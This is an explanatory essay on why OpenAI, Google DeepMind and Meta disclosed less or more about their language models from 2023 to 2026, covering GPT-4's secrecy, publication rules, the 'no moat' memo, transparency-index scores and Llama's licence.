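OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, whose success had its rivals hurrying to respond. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* runs to about 100 pages, mostly test results and a system card on risks. It gives no details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI explained this in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

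| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Described | Described | A "Transformer-style" model, no details |
| Training data | Described; OpenAI published a sample | Sources and proportions listed | "Publicly available" and licensed data, no details |
| Computing power used in training | Withheld | Published | Withheld |
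| Weights | Published in stages | Withheld | Withheld |

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to James Vincent of The Verge. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became capable of more harm. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI would be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. In 2025, some months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Altman disagreed at least in part, saying the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source.

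Sutskever's remark about being wrong seems inconsistent with his 2016 email, in which he already planned for OpenAI to become less open. He may have meant that OpenAI should never have made openness part of its public identity.

### Safety or competition

Safety can explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights, because anyone who had them could have undone its refusal training. The earlier fears about GPT-2 had not come true, but GPT-4 was much more capable, so this was limited evidence about the new model. Withholding the weights also protected OpenAI's revenue, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

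A lone criminal could have done little with GPT-4's training methods, because training the model cost more than $100 million, according to Altman. Only a few rich organisations could have used them, most obviously OpenAI's rivals, such as Google and Meta. OpenAI did have a safety argument for slowing these companies down. In the GPT-4 system card, it worried that laboratories racing each other would lower their safety standards. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI launched anyway, with an API waiting list and immediate access for paying ChatGPT customers. That makes it hard to believe that fear of a race was its main reason for withholding the methods.

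Competition most clearly explains why OpenAI withheld the model's size. No one could build or misuse a model just by knowing its parameter count, but the number would help a rival estimate OpenAI's costs and plan its own training run.

OpenAI probably made GPT-4 harder to use safely by withholding all description of its training data. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic argued that people cannot judge where a model will fail without knowing what it was trained on. The secrecy also made OpenAI's test results harder to trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, discussed an experiment in which the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised old solutions. OpenAI did check its tests for such overlap, but outsiders could not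 verify the results. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Nature that closed models were "dead-ends in science". Her employer earns its money from open models, but her complaint about reproducibility does not depend on that.

OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to withhold its training data. Training sets collected from the web contain copyrighted work, and a detailed list of their contents would help authors sue. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept the data private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

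Competition explains nearly everything OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, while safety clearly explains only the weights and perhaps some of the methods. OpenAI could reply that it needs a commercial lead to fund safety work and influence how AGI develops, so its private benefit is also the public's. But by that reasoning almost any trade secret would satisfy the promise on its old mission page, which would then mean very little. Sutskever's expectation about safety has since proved better founded, and in 2026 OpenAI cited serious cyber risks when it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest capabilities.

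### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, claiming that they had turned the non-profit into a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied by publishing the 2016 emails. The emails are good evidence that Musk knew of and accepted the plan to publish less, but weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its public promise, because other donors and the researchers it recruited had not seen them.

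By the time of the trial in 2026, the dispute was mainly about money and OpenAI's charitable status. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's $38 million in donations came with no commitment to remain a non-profit and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise to Musk, including any promise to publish. Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate appeal there,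 in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

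## Google and the decline of published methods after ChatGPT

Like OpenAI, Google published less once language models became products. Its researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and described it in public papers. After ChatGPT's release, Google began to delay some of its papers and, according to some of its staff, to withhold others.

### What rivals built on Google's papers

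*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers working at Google, described the transformer. Earlier language models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and had to finish each word before starting the next. A transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words are and combines information from them in proportion. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", for example, it can learn to connect "it" with "dog". Graphics processors do many calculations at once, so this design let developers train much larger models in the same time.

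The paper gave enough detail for others to build a transformer, and OpenAI did so within a year. The T in GPT stands for transformer, and OpenAI's models still depended on the design when Google tightened its rules, as Mora describes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In 2022 DeepMind published another influential result, showing with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. With the same computing power, a smaller model trained on more text performed better. Meta drew on this result when it trained LLaMA.

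Publishing this work raised Google's standing among researchers and helped it recruit them. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the start-up Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups.

### Tighter rules from 2023

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 led Google to declare a "code red" because managers feared for its search business. Early in 2023 the company changed its policy on AI papers. The Washington Post reported in May, citing people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change, that researchers could now publish only after the company had a chance to use their findings in products. Fox Business, summarising the report in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, attributed the change partly to concern that Google's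 own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

In April 2023 Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI (Alba and Love, 2023).

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that Google DeepMind had made its publication rules much stricter. Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary. Scientists also said DeepMind had held back research that made Google's models look weak and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's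 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

In its reply, DeepMind did not deny the delays, but said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. A six-month delay is much milder than OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4, because every competitor still gets the method. Holding back unfavourable results is more serious, because anyone judging Google's models from its published papers would get too good an impression.

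Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for science, called the change the end of an era of openness. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubted that DeepMind would release another project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. The reported delay covered generative AI rather than biology, so her example fits only loosely. But DeepMind had already become more careful with AlphaFold. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, which it released six months later for non-commercial use only.

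Google may have lost some recruits because of the publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff through public sources. In spring 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind's research and engineering staff for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened DeepMind's appeal. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected to work in a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

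Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which discloses even less than Google about how it builds its models, so most of them are unlikely to have left for the freedom to publish methods.

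In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found a company, and Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* suggested that Google had become more interested in selling Gemini than in advanced research. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones. Nolan reported no loosening of the publication rules.

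### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted an essay on an internal system arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He thought people working on open models would overtake both companies. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reports that colleagues shared the essay thousands of times. Someone then posted it on a public chat server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May.

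Patel and Ahmad (2023) said in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified that the memo came from Google. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Google did not comment on the memo's content. The memo is therefore poor evidence of Google's strategy, especially as the company was tightening control of its research at the time. The Decoder suggested that Sernau might have been responding to the new publication policy, although he did not mention it.

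Sernau's argument started from Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, outsiders had trained versions of it to follow instructions and shrunk it to run on a laptop. The training was cheap thanks to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can build a correction for it by multiplying two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer than the full table.

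Sernau estimated that such an update cost about $100. He believed the updates could accumulate, so that many people improving a small model would overtake a company that kept retraining a giant one from scratch. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was pointless, since Google's researchers regularly left for competitors and took their knowledge with them. He advised Google to publish the weights of its smaller models and gain influence over how others used them, as it had done with Android.

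Sernau's evidence that open models had nearly caught up was weak. He wrote that Vicuna, a LLaMA variant, had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot, but the test used GPT-4 as the judge, and he called the method suspect. He also reported that more than half the time people either preferred Koala, another variant, to ChatGPT or had no preference, which counts every tie in Koala's favour. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so some of its ability came from a closed model. Later in May, some of the researchers behind Koala reported that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy.

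Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI in June 2026 bore out Sernau's point about secrecy. Shazeer was one of the transformer's inventors and a leader of Google's Gemini project. Google also followed the memo's advice on small models, though the memo may not have influenced it, and now publishes the weights of its Gemma series. It builds the latest, Gemma 4, from the same research as the closed Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Sernau was also right that open models would become strong enough to worry the leading companies, as DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025.

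Sernau was wrong about customers, who paid OpenAI and Anthropic a great deal for closed models that were better or easier to use. He was also wrong about size, since the strongest open-weight models are now enormous, and nobody could have made Kimi K3 by adding $100 updates to a small model. Companies still had to pay for very large training runs, which gave the richest an advantage that he underestimated.

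### Why a laboratory stops publishing

Sernau acknowledged the objection that Google should not have to share if OpenAI would not, but replied that secrets leaked anyway. A hypothetical example with two laboratories shows why managers might still choose secrecy.

Suppose two laboratories each have a new method. Publishing gives a laboratory a benefit of 2 in recruits and standing, and gives its rival a benefit of 4 because the rival can then use the method. At first neither laboratory sells anything, so publishing has no other effect. Each is 2 better off publishing, whatever its rival does, so both publish and each gets 2 + 4 = 6.

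Then the laboratories start selling competing products, and a laboratory that publishes also loses 3 in sales, so its net payoff from publishing falls from 2 to −1.

| What the laboratories do | Before there is a product market | Once they sell competing products |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 6 each | 3 each |
| One publishes, the other withholds | Publisher 2, rival 4 | Publisher −1, rival 4 |
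| Both withhold | 0 each | 0 each |

If the rival withholds, a laboratory gets 0 by withholding and −1 by publishing. If the rival publishes, the laboratory gets 4 by withholding and 3 by publishing. Withholding is better in both cases, so both laboratories withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both published. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory deciding whether to publish does not count the 4 its rival would gain. With these numbers, laboratories stop publishing once the lost sales exceed 2, even though both would be better off if both published as long as the loss stayed below 6.

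Real laboratories face this choice repeatedly, which could help them stay open. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each would stop publishing for good if the other did. Withholding earns 4 once and nothing afterwards, while publishing earns 3 every time. If a laboratory values each round at half the one before, continuing to publish is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total, compared with 4 for withholding. Two laboratories could probably sustain that arrangement. A dozen would find it harder, because those that withhold can still read everyone else's papers and nobody can easily tell what a competitor has kept back.

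The numbers are different for a laboratory that is behind, because it has fewer customers to lose and the leader may learn little from its methods. It may also need publicity to attract recruits who would otherwise choose a more famous employer. If it loses only 1 in sales by publishing, it gains 1 overall whatever its rival does. This could explain why DeepSeek published detailed papers on its models while OpenAI did not.

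Being behind does not always make a company more open, however. Google trailed OpenAI in chatbots in 2023 and still became more secretive, probably because it had a very profitable search business to protect. OpenAI had also just shown how much a rival could gain from Google's old papers.

The dilemma often doesn't apply to safety research. A better way to test models for dangerous behaviour does little to help competitors win customers, so the publisher keeps its 2 and loses almost no sales. It may even gain if rivals adopt the test, since an accident at one laboratory could bring tighter regulation for all. But a laboratory may be reluctant to publish safety research that reveals a flaw in its own product. This matches the Financial Times's account of the papers DeepMind held back.

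### Measuring disclosure

The best measure of these changes is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. They give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its leading model. The items cover how the company built the model, including its data, computing power and methods; the model itself and its risks; and how people use it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores.

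| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |

The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed their method each time. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Many disclosed information there for the first time, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 they kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Google's six-point fall could easily come from the stricter items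 alone.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The index also began too late to capture the first drop in disclosure, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's methods and Google had tightened its publication policy months earlier.

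Developers that publish their weights averaged 50 in 2025, against 35 for closed developers, but most of this gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. The other four open developers averaged 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which had by far the best-known open models, scored 26, 32 and 31, all below the closed average. Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, scored 72.

IBM and Writer also sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what went into a model before they rely on it. Their secrets may also be worth less. IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 cost about $10 million to build, so IBM probably had little to teach companies competing at the frontier. In the invented example's terms, IBM gained more than 2 in goodwill from disclosure and lost much less than 3.

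Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects. They earned 15% of the available points there on average, compared with 25% for information about how much people used their models and 26% for computing power. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, and only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to promote the model. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorised answers, a doubt that Horace He's experiment raised about GPT-4.

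Google scored zero for basic information about Gemini 2.5, such as its size and architecture. To explain much of what it withheld, Google told the researchers that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful text where Google would collect it. It also said that figures for computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets or help people reverse-engineer the model. The worry about planted text is a reasonable ground for withholding an exact list of sources, but not a rough breakdown by language. The trade-secret argument is more convincing, and OpenAI gave the same commercial reason for withholding details of GPT-4.

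The European Union's AI Act may force some disclosure about data. It requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, and penalties began in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the Act to raise scores in later editions.

### System cards instead of papers

Many developers now describe a new model mainly in a system card or model card, which covers its tests, risks and safeguards. These documents can be long and useful, but the index scores suggest that companies share less in them about the model itself and how they built it. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for safeguards. For information about the model itself, such as its size and design, Anthropic earned 25% of the points and OpenAI earned none. Neither company earned more than three of the 34 points for explaining how it built the model.

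The GPT-2 paper gave enough detail for readers to build a similar model, and several groups did. Readers of a modern system card can learn whether the developer thinks the model might help someone make a weapon, but usually not how to train a similar one. This suits a company that wants to warn the public without helping its competitors. It is also reasonable for regulators and customers to accept safety information without training methods, as long as they can rely on the reported tests.

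Outsiders often have little way to check the companies' test results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Five of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, named the outside organisations they had hired to assess risks, but Google did not.

Cards can also arrive late or contain less than earlier ones. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that a specialist in AI governance called the report "meager". OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 card how it detected misuse and suspended or banned offenders. Its card for o3, a stronger model released two years later, had much less on the subject. Repeating the explanation would have revealed little to rivals, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving it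 out.

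## Meta's case for releasing Llama, 2023 and 2024

While OpenAI and Google were disclosing less about their models, Meta began giving its own away. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned nearly all its money from advertising, so it had fewer AI sales to protect. In February 2023 it released Llama to approved researchers. By July 2024 it had released a model that competed with the best closed ones, and Mark Zuckerberg explained the company's reasons in a long public letter.

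### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) justifies the release on scientific grounds, arguing that few researchers could afford computers large enough to study the biggest models and that this slowed work on problems such as bias and false statements. Meta trained fairly small models on a large amount of text, 1.4 trillion tokens for the two largest, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks.

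Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence barred commercial use, partly to prevent misuse. Within days the weights leaked to the forum 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

Meta had not yet settled on a strategy. In April 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that the businesses of most companies training language models led them to a closed approach, which left an opening for an "open ecosystem". He said Meta was "playing a different game" from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all rent out computing power, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 1Q'23 Earnings Update*. He also hoped to make later models more open than LLaMA, The Stack reported, but Meta still had to work out how.

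In July he said that uptake of the research model had been "vastly more than we expected" and had prompted Meta to build Llama 2. Meta approved LLaMA's users one at a time, so much of that uptake presumably came from leaked copies.

### The senators' letter

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. They argued that Meta should have expected it and appeared to have released the model without any meaningful risk assessment. They said ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA would write it. The comparison with a finished product was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a raw text predictor that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, but the senators were objecting to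 Meta letting such a model out.

They offered little evidence of actual harm. They cited people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA and took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Several of their more serious examples involved Stable Diffusion or ChatGPT. Their stronger argument was that an open release is irreversible, so criminals could keep using LLaMA whatever Meta did. They also accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and could stop a few companies from dominating AI.

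Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open source AI*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told the same outlet that the senators were practising the "politics of intimidation". That description seems too strong, since the senators asked questions and did not propose a ban. Six weeks later, Meta released a better model to far more people.

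### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with Microsoft as a partner, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it, modify it and sell products built on it. Meta also published chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, and it held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test that model's safety properly. These steps partly answered the senators, but Meta also published the raw versions, which lacked the refusal training.

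The licence was free of charge but had conditions that ordinary open-source licences do not allow. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* includes these:

- A company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion.
- Nobody could use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model.
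- Users had to obey an acceptable-use policy, which banned military uses, fraud, and the operation of critical infrastructure, among much else.
- Anyone who sued on the ground that Llama 2 or its outputs infringed their intellectual property lost the licence.

Meta counted users only for June 2023, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million users could keep using Llama 2. Fortune (2023) reported that the clause appeared to shut out rivals such as Snapchat and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Zuckerberg instead told investors that Meta had no cloud business and wanted a share of the revenue when companies like Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold access to Llama. He did not expect this to bring in much money soon, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said not to expect a separate line of revenue from Llama.

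The clause fits Fortune's account better than Zuckerberg's. If Meta had cared only about resellers, it could have written a condition about reselling, as Moonshot AI later did for Kimi K3. Because the clause was based on the number of users, it also applied to Snapchat, which sells no cloud services, but not to smaller cloud companies that resold Llama.

Meta kept the 700-million-user clause for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 but dropped the ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that from Llama 3.1 onward developers may do this if they give credit. They had to display a "Built with Llama" notice and start the new model's name with "Llama". A developer complained about the naming rule on Hugging Face in *llama3.1 license restrictions*. The rule set no minimum share of Llama outputs, so a company that took 1% of its training data from them would still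 have had to start its model's name with "Llama".

### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative asked it to stop. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the initiative cited two rules from the definition of open-source software. A licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, which the 700-million-user clause does, and it may not restrict fields of use, which the acceptable-use policy does. The initiative objected to the term "open source" and did not question Meta's wish to limit competitors. It also argued that nobody can foresee every good use of a technology. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy, it said, could block useful work on controlled drugs or critical infrastructure.

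The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) accused Meta of "open source washing", or using the label to win goodwill that the licence terms did not justify. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading misinformation about it. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology group OpenUK, acknowledged that Llama 2 did not have an approved open-source licence but called the release a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many" (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*).

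The open-source label also had legal value, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences with user thresholds do not qualify.

The Open Source Initiative said in a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, that Meta's terms had become worse and now excluded people in the European Union. That was an overstatement, because the exclusion applied only to the Llama 3.2 models that could process images, and Europeans could still use products built on them. In October 2024, Meta responded to the general charge that Llama was not open source by telling The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not cover the complexity of modern models. This is a fair point about training data, which has no exact equivalent in software. But it does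 not answer the initiative's first objection, because a rule against excluding particular companies applies as easily to a model as to a program.

### The July 2024 letter

On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. According to Fortune (2024), that version matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. Few individuals could run it, because its weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Meta therefore also supplied a compressed version.

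Zuckerberg's letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, appeared the same day. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken commercial Unix. He first argued that developers could fine-tune Llama on their own data, distil it into a smaller model, and run it without sending confidential data to another company. He added that no supplier could change the model, raise its price or alter its terms of use. He also claimed that running the 405-billion-parameter model cost roughly half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

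The claim about price depends on how busy the developer's machines are. Suppose a rented server that runs all day does work for 50 cents that would cost a dollar with GPT-4o. The rent stays the same when the server is idle, so the same work costs a dollar if the server is busy half the time and two dollars if it is busy a quarter of the time. A small company with irregular traffic would do better to pay a host that shares machines among many customers.

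The claim about control was sound for any company that kept to Meta's terms. But Zuckerberg promised freedom from a supplier's rules, while the licence let Meta alone decide whether the largest companies could use the model.

Mark Zuckerberg's case that open release would benefit Meta began with the company's experience with Apple. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose rules Apple or Google sets, and he complained that Apple taxed developers and blocked features Meta wanted to offer. Meta had estimated that one Apple privacy change would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in 2022. Zuckerberg did not want another company to gain the same power over Meta through AI.

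Zuckerberg then gave Meta's business reasons for giving Llama away. He argued that Llama needed many outside users before anyone would build good tools and chips for it, and that competition was so intense that publishing one model would not give rivals a large advantage. He also said that release did not "undercut our revenue" because Meta did not sell access to models (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Finally, he cited the savings and innovations Meta had gained from Open Compute and PyTorch.

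### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg had already made much of this case to shareholders. In February 2024 he said Meta's long-standing strategy was to open "general infrastructure" while "keeping our specific product implementations proprietary", according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). The infrastructure included Llama but not the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram or the data from people's conversations with it. He considered that data more valuable than the text Meta trained on at the start.

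Mark Zuckerberg expected outsiders to make Llama safer and cheaper to run. If the industry adopted Llama as a standard, Meta could bring other people's innovations into its products more easily, and researchers would want to work for Meta. He also argued that other open models would exist anyway, so withholding Llama would achieve little. In July 2024 he told investors that Meta was not releasing Llama out of altruism.

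In a podcast interview in April 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta had not committed to publishing every model and would withhold one if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. He did not say what change would count or who would decide, which left Meta free to stop releasing models whenever it wished. He also told investors that openness was the right approach "for us going forward", which made it a business judgement that Meta could revise, although readers of the July letter alone could easily have taken it for a principle.

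### What a closed model could have done

Zuckerberg's argument about Apple is a good reason to build a model but a weaker reason to publish it, because Meta could have escaped dependence on OpenAI or Google by training Llama and keeping the weights private. Some of the other benefits did require release.

| Benefit | Could Meta have had it with a closed Llama? |
|---|---|
| Independence from a rival's model | Yes, as soon as its own model was good enough |
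| Feedback from users | Yes, through its own apps |
| Help with recruitment | Partly, by publishing research papers |
| Outside work on Llama itself | Very little |
| Llama as an industry standard | No |
| Pressure on rivals' prices | Only by selling access cheaply |

Zuckerberg did not stress the last benefit, but Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* did, arguing that Meta could speed up its own work and undercut its rivals without damaging its advertising business. Cheap models could also complement Meta's apps, since advertisers and businesses that use the models may spend more on the apps.

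If other open models would exist anyway, as he said, Meta gave up little by publishing Llama. But it could also have kept Llama closed and used the tools that outsiders built for Mistral's models, though it would have had less influence over those tools.

Meta never published a full cost for Llama, but it disclosed that the final training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that run would have cost about $62 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. TechCrunch reported in 2025, citing court documents, that Meta's generative AI group had a 2024 budget of more than $900 million, excluding computing infrastructure. That budget was about 0.7% of Meta's $131.9 billion in advertising revenue in 2023, or 29 cents for each of the 3.1 billion people who used its apps daily. The infrastructure cost far more. Constellation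 Research's *Meta Q2 strong, tightens capital expenditure range* reported planned capital spending of $37 billion to $40 billion for 2024, though this included the computers behind advertising and recommendations.

Meta would have spent most of this money on a closed Llama too, because it needed a model for its own assistant. The benefits of publishing therefore had to outweigh only the added drawbacks, which were help to rivals, lost licensing income and the risk to Meta's reputation. In 2024, a small benefit could do that. It might no longer be enough if Meta's model became good enough for customers to pay for, because the lost income would then be much larger.

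The claim that Meta did not sell access also needs qualifying. Another court filing, which TechCrunch reported in 2025, showed that Meta took a share of the revenue from some companies that hosted Llama. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2023 that he wanted such deals, but he did not mention them in the letter.

### Whether outside work came back

Outsiders quickly made Llama cheaper to run, mainly through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. LLaMA's largest version takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 33 at 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. Zuckerberg cited this work to investors in July 2023 and hoped that it would "translate over time" into savings on Meta's own infrastructure. Meta has not published a figure for any such saving, and its own engineers largely control the software that runs its models in data centres.

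Meta also adopted outside research on how to train models. In Llama 3 it used direct preference optimisation, a method from Stanford that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The Stanford researchers had tested the method on GPT-2 and models from EleutherAI, so Meta did benefit from open models, but ones that others had released. Meta could have read the paper and used the method in a closed model.

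### Whether Llama became a standard

By August 2024 Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads from Hugging Face, more than 20 million of them in the previous month, and over 60,000 derivative models. Hugging Face counts file requests, so a test server that fetches the model whenever it starts adds a download each time, while a cloud company can download Llama once and serve thousands of customers. Many of the derivatives were just quantised copies. The counts show that Llama was very popular with developers but are weak evidence of how much work they did with it.

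Meta also said that Llama's use at some of its largest cloud partners had grown tenfold between January and July, but did not give the starting figure. It named AT&T, DoorDash and Goldman Sachs among the companies using Llama. Big companies often use several models, so a company on the list may use Llama only for a small project.

Llama became the model that toolmakers supported first, which was part of what Zuckerberg wanted. But the same tools soon ran other companies' models, and many hosts copied the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer could replace Llama without rebuilding an application. Meta had no equivalent of Google's Play Store to withhold from developers who left Llama.

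### Why Zuckerberg thought release was safer

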